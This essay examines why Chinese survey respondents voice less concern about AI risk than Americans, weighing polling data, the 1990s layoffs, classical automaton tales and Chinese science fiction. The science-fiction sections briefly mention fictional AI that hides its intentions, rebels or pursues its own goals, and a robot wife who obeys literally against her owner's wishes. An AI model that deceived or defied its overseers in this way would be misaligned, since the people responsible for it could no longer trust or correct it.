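# Chinese science fiction, state media and public attitudes to AI risk

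## How worried Chinese people say they are about AI

People in China are far more likely than people in the United States to say that the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) outweigh its risks. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In China, 69% of respondents said the benefits outweigh the risks, compared with 35% in the United States.

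There are several competing explanations for how worried Chinese people say they are about AI. One is that Chinese officials and state media present AI as national development that the government keeps safe, and the public may have adopted this view. Another is that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions make people in China less afraid of AI. A third is that attitudes to AI reflect people's experience of decades of fast growth, the upheaval that came with it and the everyday use of new technology. Science fiction, especially that of the novelist Liu Cixin, may also influence these attitudes.

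"AI risk" here means any harm that people expect from AI, from job loss and surveillance to loss of human control. The most extreme is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Someone can worry a lot about one of these harms and hardly at all about another. Most polls ask about AI in general, so readers cannot tell from the headline figures which harm a respondent had in mind.

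### The size of the gap

Since 2022 the polling company Ipsos has asked people in a changing set of countries whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". That year 78% agreed in China and 35% in the United States. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI data from the Stanford University institute HAI, records a nine-point rise in China by spring 2025, which puts the Chinese figure at about 87%. (Ipsos gave HAI the Chinese data for 2025 directly, and they may not appear in Ipsos's own reports.) The American figure was still below 45%, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk that cites the same report. In China, 84% agreed with a separate Ipsos statement, that such products "make me excited", and secondary accounts sometimes confuse the two Chinese figures.

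*Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), by the communications firm Edelman, presents an online poll of about 1,000 people in each of five countries, conducted in October 2025. In China 87% of respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Edelman counted people as trusting AI if they chose one of the top four points on a nine-point scale. It also classified people as "embracing" or "rejecting" the growing use of AI, based on whether they chose "resistant", "hesitant", "comfortable", "enthusiastic" or "passionate". Edelman counted the hesitant as rejecting AI, so the 49% of Americans classified that way include people who may only be unsure.

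| Survey | Question or answer | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillespie and colleagues, 2025 | Benefits of AI outweigh its risks | 69% | 35% |
| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI, 2025 | AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | about 87% | below 45% |
| Edelman, 2025 | Trust AI | 87% | 32% |
| Edelman, 2025 | Enthusiastic or passionate about growing AI use | 54% | 17% |
| Edelman, 2025 | Resistant or hesitant about growing AI use | 10% | 49% |
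| Edelman, 2025 | "People like me" will miss the gains from generative AI | 26% | 54% |

The gap is partly due to unusual pessimism among Americans, so Chinese optimism can't fully explain it. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on a 2026 survey of 32 countries, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. Most Americans called AI's current effect on society mixed, but 35% called it negative and only 10% positive. Other English-speaking countries lean the same way, but less strongly.

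### Which harms worry people

The China summary of *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, reports that only 10% of Chinese respondents thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Yet 67% were concerned about negative outcomes, and 51% had experienced or observed some. The most common problem was inaccurate output, reported by 62%. Seventy per cent were unsure whether they could trust online content because it might be AI-generated, and 86% wanted laws and action against AI-generated misinformation. While 63% thought AI regulation was necessary, 69% thought current safeguards were sufficient.

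The evidence on job loss is mixed too. According to a figure cited by Asterisk, 49% of Chinese respondents believe AI will replace jobs. Gillespie and colleagues found that two in five employees across 47 countries expected AI to replace jobs in their own area. The wording of the questions may differ, but these figures don't suggest that people in China think their jobs are unusually safe. But in Edelman's poll, 71% in China and 40% in the United States thought that generative AI, which produces text and images, would improve most people's working lives rather than damage them. Answers also varied by income in both countries, though the difference between the countries was larger. In the poorest quarter of Chinese respondents, 36% expected people like themselves to lose out, compared with 47% in the richest quarter of Americans.

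The most detailed Chinese answers on existential risk come from students. In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 518 students there and 510 at Tsinghua University. These are the country's two most prestigious universities. They recruited respondents through online forums open only to current students. They paid each respondent 3 to 20 yuan through the messaging app WeChat, which also let them block repeat answers.

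About 80% of the students agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% thought the reverse. About 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. That combination is unusual, since AI optimists in other countries tend to want less regulation. But the 85% figure is hard to interpret, because nobody knows what share of Chinese students would tell a pollster that the government should not regulate something.

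Surveillance was the AI risk that most concerned the students. Misinformation came second and existential risk third in their combined rankings. Among possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. When asked directly whether AI might threaten the existence of the human race, 17% of the students agreed and 64% disagreed. In a YouGov poll with very similar wording, 44% of American adults thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction. The students also leaned against a six-month worldwide pause in developing large AI systems, by 43% to 35%, while YouGov found 58 to 61% of Americans in favour of a pause.

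Two comparisons with the United States don't fit the better-known finding that Chinese people worry less about AI than Americans do. The research group Rethink Priorities asked American adults a nearly identical ranking question, and they also placed AI last among threats to humanity, so the low rank doesn't show that the Chinese students were unusually calm about AI. The Chinese survey also used Rethink Priorities' exact question about worry in daily life, and here the students were more worried than the Americans. Only 49% of them reported little or no worry, compared with 72% of American adults. However, students at two elite universities are a poor match for a whole adult population, and the American polls and the Chinese one were about a year apart.

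Among the later surveys, neither the China summary from the University of Melbourne and KPMG nor Edelman's poll gives a Chinese figure for fear of extinction or of losing control to AI. The students' answers remain the main evidence on those fears, but students are not representative of China's 1.4 billion people.

### Trust alongside attention to risk

The Chinese Social Mentality Survey, used in *Beyond Risk Reduction* (2026), has national data on the broader question of how trust and worry go together. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences ran the survey between October 2024 and February 2025, visiting households in 314 urban and rural communities across 31 provinces and collecting 10,294 valid responses. Respondents rated statements about AI's benefits and about its risks, including job displacement, privacy violations and algorithmic bias, from 1 to 7. The average was 4.97 for benefits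 and 4.50 for risks. Both are above the midpoint of 4, so the typical respondent saw both considerable benefit and considerable risk.

The researchers wanted to test a common assumption, that people who trust a technology see less danger in it. They divided trust in automated technology into four parts. A "trusting stance" is a general readiness to rely on such technology. The other three are beliefs that it is competent, that it is benevolent (acts in the user's interest) and that it has integrity (keeps to accepted principles). All four went with seeing more benefits. For risks the pattern split:

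- People who believed more strongly in AI's benevolence saw fewer risks (a coefficient of −0.20).
- People with a more trusting stance saw slightly *more* risks (0.07).
- Beliefs about competence and integrity had no reliable link with perceived risk in the main analysis.

The researchers call this combination of openness and alertness "vigilant trust". They reason that people who are willing to engage with AI take in more information about it, both good and bad. Consistent with this, respondents who knew more about AI saw both more benefits and more risks. Respondents who saw more risk were also more willing to accept AI, though the link was weak (0.06, against 0.30 for perceived benefits).

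*Beyond Risk Reduction* gives three possible explanations for that last finding. People who think hard about AI may notice its dangers and use it anyway. People may give expected benefits more weight than risks when deciding whether to use AI. Or, in a country where institutions endorse AI and deploy it quickly, people may have come to regard risk as a normal part of progress. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Acceptance also varied by use, from 5.66 out of 7 for household robots to 3.96 for virtual companions.

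The effects are small, and the four kinds of trust together with knowledge of AI explain only about 9% of the variation in perceived risk. The main analysis also leaves out everyone who answered "do not know" on key questions, which cuts the sample by more than a third, to 6,617. Of those who remained, 89.5% had at least a high school degree, a far higher share than among Chinese adults generally. The study is good evidence that trust and worry coexist among Chinese people who have opinions about AI, but it has no American sample, so it can't be used to tell whether they coexist more often in China than in the United States.

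### Samples, guarded answers and wording

The best-known comparisons between China and the United States rely largely on online samples. In emerging economies, such samples tend to include too many young, urban and educated people, who are usually keener on AI. This probably inflates the Chinese figures somewhat but is unlikely to explain the gap between the two countries. Edelman, which set quotas for age, gender and region in both countries, puts internet access at 92% in China and 93% in the United States. Stanford HAI notes that the differences between countries in the University of Melbourne survey remain after controlling for age and education.

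Guarded answers are harder to rule out. Chinese respondents live under censorship, and some may hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes. Pollsters are careful too. Edelman asked respondents in the other four countries whether they trust government leaders or regulators to tell the truth about AI, but did not ask this in China. The Chinese Social Mentality Survey was approved by the government and conducted in people's homes, which may have encouraged safe answers. However, the students ranked surveillance as their top worry even though they had handed over their WeChat IDs to get paid. They did not have to name anyone who does the surveillance, so the result shows only that they were willing to voice some worries. A list experiment, in which respondents report how many items on a list they agree with but not which ones, could estimate how much people hold back. None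 of the surveys described here used this method.

Another problem, which may matter as much, is that people in some populations are readier than others to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. Edelman's Chinese results seem to show this. The firm asked respondents whether they trusted eleven kinds of people, from friends and scientists to chief executives and online influencers, to tell the truth about generative AI. In China, between 80% and 88% said they trusted each kind, while the American figures ranged from 27% to 71%. People in China probably see more difference between a scientist and an influencer than those answers suggest.

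Questions that force a choice between two opposite statements avoid this problem because respondents can't simply agree by default. Edelman asked several, including whether generative AI would lift people out of poverty or push more people into it. On the six questions about AI's effects for which it gives full national figures, China and the United States differ by 26 to 40 points, compared with 55 on the plain trust question. Better wording therefore narrows the gap, perhaps by a third or a half, but doesn't eliminate it.

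People may also approve of AI without being enthusiastic about it. Someone who thinks AI is unavoidable has good reason to call it beneficial, trust it and start using it. In Edelman's poll, 85% of Chinese respondents who trusted AI agreed that generative AI was "being forced upon me whether I want it or not", compared with 48% of Americans who trusted AI. Since 87% of the Chinese sample trusted AI, nearly three quarters of all Chinese respondents both trusted it and felt they had no say. Respondents' readiness to agree with survey statements will have raised both the 85% and the 87%, but even after a generous allowance for this, a large group both trusted AI and felt it was being forced on them.

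### The experience explanation

In its simplest form, the experience explanation is that Chinese people use AI more, and people who use a tool and find it helpful tend to trust it. More than 80% of Chinese employees regularly use AI at work, against 58% worldwide, according to University of Melbourne data in Stanford HAI's report. Edelman found that in Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States, trust in AI was 36 to 45 points higher among people whom generative AI had helped to understand complex ideas than among those who had noticed no effect. Edelman gives no such comparison for China, and the causation could be reversed, since people who already trust AI are more likely to use it and find it helpful.

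A second explanation is that, within one generation, new technology in China arrived together with visible improvements in daily life. Asterisk points out that the country had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it by 2025. China also moved straight from cash to mobile payment, which reached people who had never had a bank card. People who remember these changes can reasonably expect the next technology to help as well.

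The essay in Asterisk accepts this but argues that the same history also taught people to be afraid. In the 1990s the Chinese government exposed state enterprises to market competition, and many began to lose a lot of money. From 1997 it kept the strategic firms and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse, under the slogan "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. The worst losses were in the industrial northeast. In Tiexi, a factory district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. They lost much more than wages, because the work unit, or *danwei*, had also provided housing, medical care, schooling, pensions and most of a person's social life. The government set up re-employment centres and living allowances, but the money was often too little or never arrived.

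Meanwhile, in the south, the economy of the Pearl River Delta, next to Hong Kong, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. As some people got rich and others fell behind, many concluded that those who failed had only themselves to blame. Villagers in the northeastern province of Liaoning told the anthropologist Xiang Biao that they looked down on neighbours who could not find well-paid work abroad. Officials described the reforms as inevitable. If a change can't be stopped and nobody will rescue the people it leaves behind, it makes sense to join in early. Xiang calls this the "last bus" mentality, in which people suspect that "every bus is the last bus" and fear that if they miss the present opportunity they will miss everything.

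According to the essay, the habit outlived the layoffs and spread well beyond the northeast. Around 2000 people rushed to learn English, and crowds filled stadiums to shout English phrases together. In the late 2010s they rushed to learn programming. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI. In 2026 retirees and office workers queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on the user's own device. The state had issued several warnings about its security, so people who simply followed official guidance would have stayed at home. The essay argues that such people look like enthusiasts to a pollster, but many of them are trying not to become obsolete.

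This is an interpretation of history, and no survey has yet tied memories of the layoffs to opinions about AI. Some of the polling supports it, above all the 85% who trust AI and feel it is forced on them, but other results fit less well. If fear of exclusion drove most Chinese approval, many respondents should expect to lose out, yet in Edelman's forced-choice question 74% expected people like themselves to make great gains from generative AI. Perhaps they feel sure they won't be left behind this time, but then confidence would explain their approval as much as fear does. The fear is also not unique to China. Gillespie and colleagues report that half of employees across their 47 countries feel they will be left behind if they do not use AI at work.

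The American Midwest lost its factories too, but Americans have mostly drawn the opposite lesson about automation. Asterisk argues that Americans who call for regulation or a pause believe they can still steer the change, a choice Chinese workers never had in the 1990s. If so, the layoffs alone cannot explain the difference in attitudes. Political conditions must also matter, which means the explanation based on experience depends partly on the rival explanation, state framing.

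Comparing age groups is a rough way to check whether personal memory of the layoffs strongly affects attitudes to AI. Chinese people over 55 were at least in their late twenties when the layoffs peaked, while those under 35 were small children or not yet born. Yet in Edelman's poll, trust in AI was 88% among the younger group and 86% among the older. In the United States it fell from 40% to 23%. The similarity in China does not rule out an effect from the layoffs. Families and schools could have passed the lesson on, as the essay's account of a society-wide habit implies, and an online panel probably reaches few former factory workers from Shenyang. A better test would compare the northeast, which had the worst layoffs, with the Pearl River Delta, which grew rich in the same years. The Chinese Social Mentality Survey covered the provinces of both, but *Beyond Risk Reduction* does not break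 down its results by region.

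## Traditional thought as an explanation for low concern

The cultural explanation of low concern about AI holds only if Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions express fairly little worry about powerful or human-like machines and still influence people today. The old texts give only mixed support for the first condition.

### Artificial people in old texts

The best-known Chinese story about a robot is in the *Liezi*, a Daoist book attributed to a philosopher of the 5th century BCE but probably compiled in the 3rd or 4th century CE. A craftsman named Yan Shi shows King Mu of Zhou a figure that walks, sings and dances so well that the king takes it for a man. Near the end of the performance, it winks at the king's concubines. The king wants to execute Yan Shi, who pulls the figure apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and paint. *Peculiar Devices* (Sun, 2025) quotes a translation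 in which the king then asks, "Can human skill truly match the work of Nature itself?"

The ending matters because people now cite the story as evidence of what Chinese people thought about robots. In Bourne's *The Ancient Imagination Behind China's AI Ambition*, the angry and fearful king orders the robot dismantled, which makes the story a warning. In the *Liezi* itself, the king ends up delighted and takes both the craftsman and the figure home. He is angry at first because he thinks the figure is a man flirting with his concubines, and he calms down once he learns it is a machine.

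Some stories from the Tang dynasty (618–907) are about machines that simply work as intended. Sun retells one in which a county magistrate builds wooden figures that pour wine for guests, and sing and play music to any guest who hasn't finished a drink. In another, a wooden monk holds out a bowl and calls "Alms!" when it is full. People enjoy hearing it speak so much that its inventor makes thousands of coins a day.

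Other Tang writers were more interested in the trouble that lifelike figures could cause. *Tang Dynasty Rhapsodies on Puppetry* (Milburn, 2025) discusses two 9th-century literary pieces. One retells the story of King Mu. The other is about a real siege in 200 BCE, when the Xiongnu, a people from north of China, trapped the first Han emperor. In the Tang version, the Chinese carve a beautiful wooden woman and tell the Xiongnu ruler's wife that she will be his new consort. The jealous wife then persuades him to let the emperor go, so the machine saves the dynasty by deceiving its enemy.

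The philosophers were harsher. In the *Zhuangzi*, a founding text of Daoism, a gardener refuses to draw water from a well with a simple lever because he would be ashamed to, though he knows how it works. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives*, a report on a 2020 workshop, quotes the reason: "where there are subtle doings, there is sure to be a scheming mind". Sun also quotes the Confucian *Book of Rites*, which prescribes death for people who confuse the masses with "peculiar devices".

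The gardener worries about what a tool does to its user's character, and the *Book of Rites* is concerned with public order. These passages are hostile to machines, but they are not about machines escaping human control. The closest modern equivalents are worries about misinformation or relying too much on AI, rather than existential risk. Daoism is still a source of such criticism. In *A Daoist-Inspired Critique of AI's Promises*, D'Ambrosio (2025) uses it to question claims about AI's power to predict and control.

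It is also unclear how much the philosophers' opinions affected anyone else. Zhang Baichun, a historian of technology who spoke at the Berggruen Institute's workshop, pointed out that people kept inventing things under one dynasty after another despite the philosophers' disdain. If that disdain didn't stop people from building machines, there is no strong reason to think a passage more favorable to technology elsewhere in the classics makes people calm about AI.

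Some writers now credit traditional thought with making China comfortable with AI, but earlier writers saw it as an obstacle to science. Early in the 20th century, reformers such as Chen Duxiu and Li Dazhao called for a complete change in Chinese thought, partly because they believed that tradition had rejected science and technology. The British scholar Joseph Needham later suggested that Confucianism and Daoism were among the reasons China had no scientific revolution.

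### Bing Song's argument

Bing Song makes the fullest case for the cultural explanation in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*. Song directs the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, a research organisation that has brought Chinese philosophers and AI scientists together since 2017.

Song begins with the idea that humans are not the centre of the cosmos. In the *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, which influenced Confucianism and Daoism, heaven, earth and humanity make up the universe, and people do well by following nature's laws. Buddhism gives humans even less importance, regarding them as one of many equal kinds of sentient being. Song then argues that people in these traditions have always lived alongside beings that are more capable than humans in some ways. Daoism has many immortals, and an AI could be "just another form of super-being". People who never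 thought humans were supreme should therefore find a superior machine less alarming.

The philosopher Gai Fei said at the Berggruen Institute's workshop that supernatural beings in Chinese mythology are often benign and deal regularly with people, and that in Daoism humans can become deities. On this view, a superhuman AI need not be a rival, and people might even use it to become superhuman. But Chinese folklore also has plenty of malicious ghosts and fox spirits, so familiarity with supernatural beings could just as well make people wary.

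Song also thinks Chinese culture is unusually open to change. In the *I Ching* the universe is constantly changing, and Buddhists believe that the world as we perceive it is impermanent. On this view, uncertainty is a normal part of life, so a future full of intelligent machines is less shocking.

Song also attributes the lack of panic to doubt among many Chinese philosophers that machines will ever be more intelligent than humans. People who don't expect a superior machine don't need the idea of immortals to help them accept one, and their calm should fade as AI improves. Some Chinese scientists never shared this doubt. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang Tiejun, of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, argued in 2015 that there was no fundamental barrier to building a machine that surpassed the human brain.

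Song says many Chinese philosophers do fear that AI will reduce human autonomy and leave people without a purpose. Confucians seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten the family duties central to their ethics. Song also says that respect for nature can be a reason to suppress some AI, since AI is not a natural development. Song edited a Chinese collection of essays by 17 thinkers, published in 2020. The contents listed in the Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom* range from a chapter on building a harmonious society of humans and AI to one by Zhao Tingyang on why endless technological progress may be "a dangerous gamble".

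The argument also doesn't show why beliefs about human status would make people less concerned about safety. Someone who accepts that humans aren't supreme may feel less insulted by a machine that outperforms them, but the machine could still take their job or escape human control. Belief in immortals gives people no reason to expect that AI will treat them well. And Song's evidence is mostly about philosophers, while the surveys are about the general public.

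*Machine Decision Is Not Final* (2025), a collection of essays on AI and China, replies to Song in an excerpt published by Big Think. It notes that early followers of the schools Song relies on often condemned machines, but it also gives examples of the opposite. Buddhists were among the first to adopt printing, and they now use smartphone rituals and robot monks. Daoist alchemists swallowed crystals and metals in the hope of making their bodies immortal. Europe was just as divided. It industrialised early, yet a 19th-century German critic called photography blasphemous because no machine could capture God's image.

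According to the excerpt, claims of a natural sympathy between Chinese philosophy and AI also "can easily serve national business interests" and geopolitical ambitions. A company that sells robots, or a government that wants to lead the world in AI, benefits from the idea that Chinese people have been ready for AI for 2,000 years. These interests are a reason to ask for better evidence, but they don't make the idea false. The warning also applies poorly to Song, who calls for less competition and less pursuit of wealth.

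Recent culture, rather than traditional thought, could also shape concern about AI. In extracts published by Urbanomic (2023), Shuang Frost traces the popular Chinese term *heikeji*, or "black technology", to a Japanese series of novels that began in 1998. In Japanese, the term referred to technology beyond human understanding, with unlimited potential for both creation and destruction. The Chinese version, which caught on around 2016, kept the sense of enormous power but lost the sense of danger. It now describes technologies, above all AI, that people hope will transform society for the better.

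### Three frameworks

Psychologists have tried to make such ideas testable. In *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) propose historical, religious and exposure frameworks to explain why people in Asia might accept machines more readily than people in the West.

Early societies in both Asia and the West probably believed in animism, the idea that objects and natural things have spirits. Yam and colleagues argue that over the last 3,000 years, Buddhism and Shinto, Japan's native religion, kept some of this belief, while Western thought came to treat humans as unique. People in the West therefore see machines as outsiders that may pose a "realistic" threat to their jobs and a "symbolic" threat to their sense of being special. People in Asia can see machines as part of the natural world.

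Animism might well reduce the symbolic threat, but it is hard to see how it would reduce the threat to jobs. The contrast with the West is also less clear than it looks. Yam and colleagues describe medieval Christianity's "great chain of being", which ranked everything from rocks up to God and placed angels above humans, so Christians also grew up with the idea of beings more capable than themselves. The article's main example of living animism is Japanese Shinto rather than a Chinese tradition.

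The exposure framework suggests that people may like machines because they have encountered useful ones, or because films and comics have shown them friendly ones, rather than because of ancient beliefs. Asia has more industrial robots than Europe or the Americas, and Japanese students who had seen a real robot were less negative about robots than those who hadn't. But exposure can also disappoint people when they see machines fail.

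The robot studies that Yam and colleagues review have mixed results. In one, Chinese and Korean participants liked and trusted social robots more than Germans did. In another, Japanese and Europeans were about equally afraid of robots. In a third, both Japanese and American participants preferred humans to robots and associated robots with weapons, though the association was slightly stronger among Americans. Yam and colleagues acknowledge that most of the mechanisms they propose are untested. They also expect Confucian values to make people less accepting of some machines, since leaving the care of one's parents to a robot conflicts with the duty to look after them.

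### Chatbots as company

Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine carried out one of the more careful tests, in two studies published in 2025. They asked whether people from East Asia are more open to bonding with a chatbot, and whether anthropomorphism explains it. Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human qualities, such as consciousness or feeling, to things that are not human. *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* (Setionago, 2025) summarizes the studies briefly.

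The first study had 675 students at a Canadian university, 62% of East Asian descent and the rest of European descent. They rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger and a chatbot. Both groups rated the chatbot lowest, but the European group preferred the stranger to the chatbot by about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). The gap in the East Asian group was less than a quarter as large.

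The students then read the same text conversation, after which one person reported feeling emotionally close to the other party. The researchers told half the students that the other party was a human and half that it was a chatbot. Both ethnic groups approved less of the friendship with the chatbot and found it more unnerving, but the difference was larger among students of European descent.

The two groups did not differ significantly in animism, which is a problem for any theory based on animist religion. They differed in general anthropomorphism, but this did not explain the difference in how much they expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot. The only item on the scale that did explain it was about how conscious the average robot is, and the researchers chose that item after seeing the data.

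Students of East Asian descent who were born outside Canada expected to enjoy the chatbot slightly more than those born in Canada. This suggests people pick up the attitude from the society around them. But growing up in China exposes a person to popular chatbots and Chinese media as well as Confucian or Buddhist ideas.

For the second study, the researchers recruited 984 adults: 360 in the United States, 314 in China and 310 in Japan. They published their main predictions before analysing the data and used a new eight-question scale for anthropomorphism of technology. Chinese participants expected to enjoy a chatbot less than a friend but more than a stranger, while Americans expected to enjoy it less than either. Chinese participants approved about equally of someone else's friendship with a human or with a chatbot, while Americans clearly preferred the human. The difference in how unnerving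 people found the chatbot was not statistically significant.

This time Chinese participants scored higher than Americans on animism and on both measures of anthropomorphism. Anthropomorphism of technology explained part of the difference between the countries in expected enjoyment, even when the researchers accounted for exposure to technology. They concluded that anthropomorphism matters more than exposure. That conclusion is shaky because they measured exposure with a single question about "advanced technology" in daily life, and a rough measure tends to make a cause look weaker than it is. Xiaoice, a Chinese social chatbot, has had more than 600 million registered users since 2014, so exposure to chatbots in particular could matter a lot.

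Another problem is that about a third of the Chinese participants failed a question about whether the conversation was with a human or a chatbot, compared with a tenth of the Americans. The researchers excluded those who failed, but the significant differences between countries remained when they included everyone. The data are also correlational, so it is unclear whether seeing chatbots as human-like leads people to enjoy them more or the reverse.

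*Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a broadly similar pattern in Chinese and American social media posts about chatbots and voice assistants. Americans saw these agents more as tools and had mixed feelings about them. In both countries, people who found the agents warm tended to view them more positively.

None of this measures fear of AI. Folk and colleagues asked about conversations that participants had only imagined, and someone can enjoy talking to an AI and still worry about surveillance, unemployment or extinction. Anthropomorphism might make some fears worse, because a person who believes that a machine has a mind has more reason to wonder what it wants. King Mu, for example, was angry only while he thought the machine was a man.

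### Comparing China with other countries

If tradition were decisive, Japan, South Korea and Singapore should resemble China in their low concern about AI, and countries without these traditions should not. Ipsos' 2022 survey allows a simple check, though it predates ChatGPT, so people had less experience of AI.

| Country | More benefits than drawbacks | Main religious and philosophical traditions |
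|---|---|---|
| China | 78% | Confucian, Daoist, Buddhist |
| Saudi Arabia | 76% | Muslim |
| India | 71% | Hindu, with a large Muslim minority |
| Peru | 70% | Christian |
| South Korea | 62% | Confucian, Buddhist, Christian |
| Japan | 42% | Shinto, Buddhist, Confucian |
| United States | 35% | Christian |

Japan was 36 points below China and only seven above the United States. Saudi Arabia and Peru, which have little Confucian or Buddhist heritage, were within eight points of China. In Ipsos' 2024 survey, Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country, reached 80%, close to China's 83%. A Confucian or Buddhist heritage is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for optimism about AI. Many of the most optimistic countries are middle-income, which better fits the explanation based on experience of rapid growth.

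Japan fits the cultural explanation especially badly. Yam and colleagues find animism most visible there, yet the Japanese participants in the second chatbot study anthropomorphised technology less than the Chinese did. South Korea fits better, since it is rich and still far more optimistic than the United States. But it also went from poverty to wealth within living memory, so tradition is not the only possible reason for its optimism.

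A survey question about harm gives the cultural explanation more support. Yam and colleagues cite global surveys from 2020 in which people in Latin America and North America worried most about harm from AI making decisions, while people in East and Southeast Asia worried much less. The cultural explanation is meant to account for fear of AI, and Peruvians may fear AI even if they see many benefits in it.

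Shared tradition is only a rough control, because the countries also differ in income, politics, media and population age. Their traditions differ too, since Shinto is Japanese and South Korea has many Christians. China's Communist government spent decades attacking religion and Confucianism, most violently during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976, so traditional ideas may have less influence there than in Japan. Survey habits also matter, since Japanese respondents tend to avoid strong answers. Singapore would be a closer match, because about three quarters of its citizens are of Chinese descent, but Ipsos did not include it in 2022. Even there, a difference from China could come from Singapore's wealth or government rather than from a weaker tradition.

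## AI in Chinese science fiction and in Liu Cixin's work

Science fiction, which is more recent than the classics, may also have influenced Chinese attitudes to AI. If it had made people calm about AI, we would expect most of its machines to be harmless. Chinese writers mostly portrayed robots as helpful servants until the late 1970s, but since then they have often written about machines that replace people or leave them to die.

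### Strong nations and obedient robots

Critics often trace Chinese science fiction to *The Future of New China* (1902), an unfinished novel by the reformer Liang Qichao. In it, as Bourne describes, political reform has made China a world power by 1962. In *After 1989* (2015), the literary scholar Mingwei Song finds the same hope in the novels that followed, which feature submarines, flying cars and moon colonies. These books tied technology to China's recovery more than a century before the government's 2017 AI plan, though they are about national strength rather than intelligent machines.

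After the Communist Party took power in 1949, science fiction became a way to teach science to children. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *China*, a typical story had patriotic scientists as heroes, a lesson in natural science and a near future that young readers could expect to see. At a 2020 seminar summarised in the Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives in Contemporary Chinese Science Fictions*, the science fiction scholar Wu Yan said that writers of this period hardly distinguished between robots, AI and computers, which they called "electronic brains". They portrayed all of them as obedient and educational. Some stories used the term "artificial intelligence", although critics in China, following the Soviet Union, were attacking AI as a pseudo-science in the 1950s and 1960s.

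These stories best fit the idea of a reassuring Chinese tradition, but their influence today is probably small. Science fiction disappeared during the Cultural Revolution, and anyone who read these stories as a child before 1966 is now at least in their late sixties. In Edelman's poll, older Chinese people trusted AI no more than younger ones.

### Robots that learn, 1978–1983

Science fiction came back quickly once the government lifted its restrictions, and nearly a thousand titles appeared between 1978 and 1983. Wu Yan says writers began to explore AI in more depth in this period. Xiao Jianheng, who had written about a robot dog in the 1960s, took up algorithms, machine learning and machines' awareness of their surroundings. Wei Yahua wrote about the moral rules robots should follow.

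The SF Encyclopedia's *Wei Yahua* describes two linked stories. In "I Decide to Divorce My Robot Wife" (1981), overpopulation forces most men to settle for an android instead of a wife. A scientist chooses the submissive "traditional Chinese model", Lili, who obeys him so literally that she accidentally destroys his research papers. In the sequel (1982), he orders her to educate herself. She reads the history of feminism, decides that he is a chauvinist and demands a divorce. Much of the story is a courtroom argument about her programming.

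Wei presented the first story as a lesson about flaws in the Laws of Robotics, the American writer Isaac Asimov's fictional rules that robots must obey people and never harm them. Lili obeys her husband literally, doing what he says rather than what he wants, which resembles misalignment. But Wei was mainly satirising marriage and Chinese society, and the court case draws more on China's new marriage law than on computing.

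In 1982, critics singled out the stories as subversive. The next year, a government campaign against "spiritual pollution" ended the boom. The magazine now called *Science Fiction World* lost its state funding but survived. Mingwei Song says the campaign also silenced older writers, such as Zheng Wenguang, who had begun to add darker reflections on Chinese politics to their fiction. Chinese science fiction was therefore optimistic partly because officials had punished writers for making it less optimistic.

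### AI in everyday life

Wu Yan says that from 1984 AI stories became more numerous and varied, and that many were about competition between humans and the species that might succeed them. He adds that people who had seen robots as servants began to worry about robots' moral codes, and that later generations worried about AI that hides its intentions or rebels.

The researcher Sanfeng, who also spoke at the 2020 seminar, said that writers such as Xia Jia, Chen Qiufan and Hao Jingfang had more recently become interested in neural networks, which learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Many had also moved their stories closer to the present. Sanfeng sees a strong influence from *Black Mirror*, a British television series about the damage new technology does to ordinary lives, in Xia's "Into the River", Baoshu's "My Girl", Chen's "The Algorithms for Life" and Hao's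 "The Question of Love".

Hao's collection *Humanity's Other Shore* (2017) is a good example of these writers' worries. In "Where Are You", Ren Yi's company has developed a program that imitates its owner's voice and personality and stands in when the owner is busy. When Ren quarrels with his girlfriend, the program comforts her in his voice before he can speak, and she finds it insincere. In "Immortality Hospital", a man sneaks into a hospital to see his dying mother, then goes home to find another, healthy mother. The hospital has been "curing" patients by replacing them with clones whose minds develop under the guidance of computer chips.

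Huang (2024), in *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other*, compares Hao's stories with Asimov's. Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators. His robots become more human as they grow more intelligent, whereas Hao's AI becomes less human and develops goals of its own. Hao worries most that people will come to see themselves as nothing more than data, and so start to resemble AI. Asimov, the American, is the more reassuring writer in this comparison, but two authors can't represent their countries.

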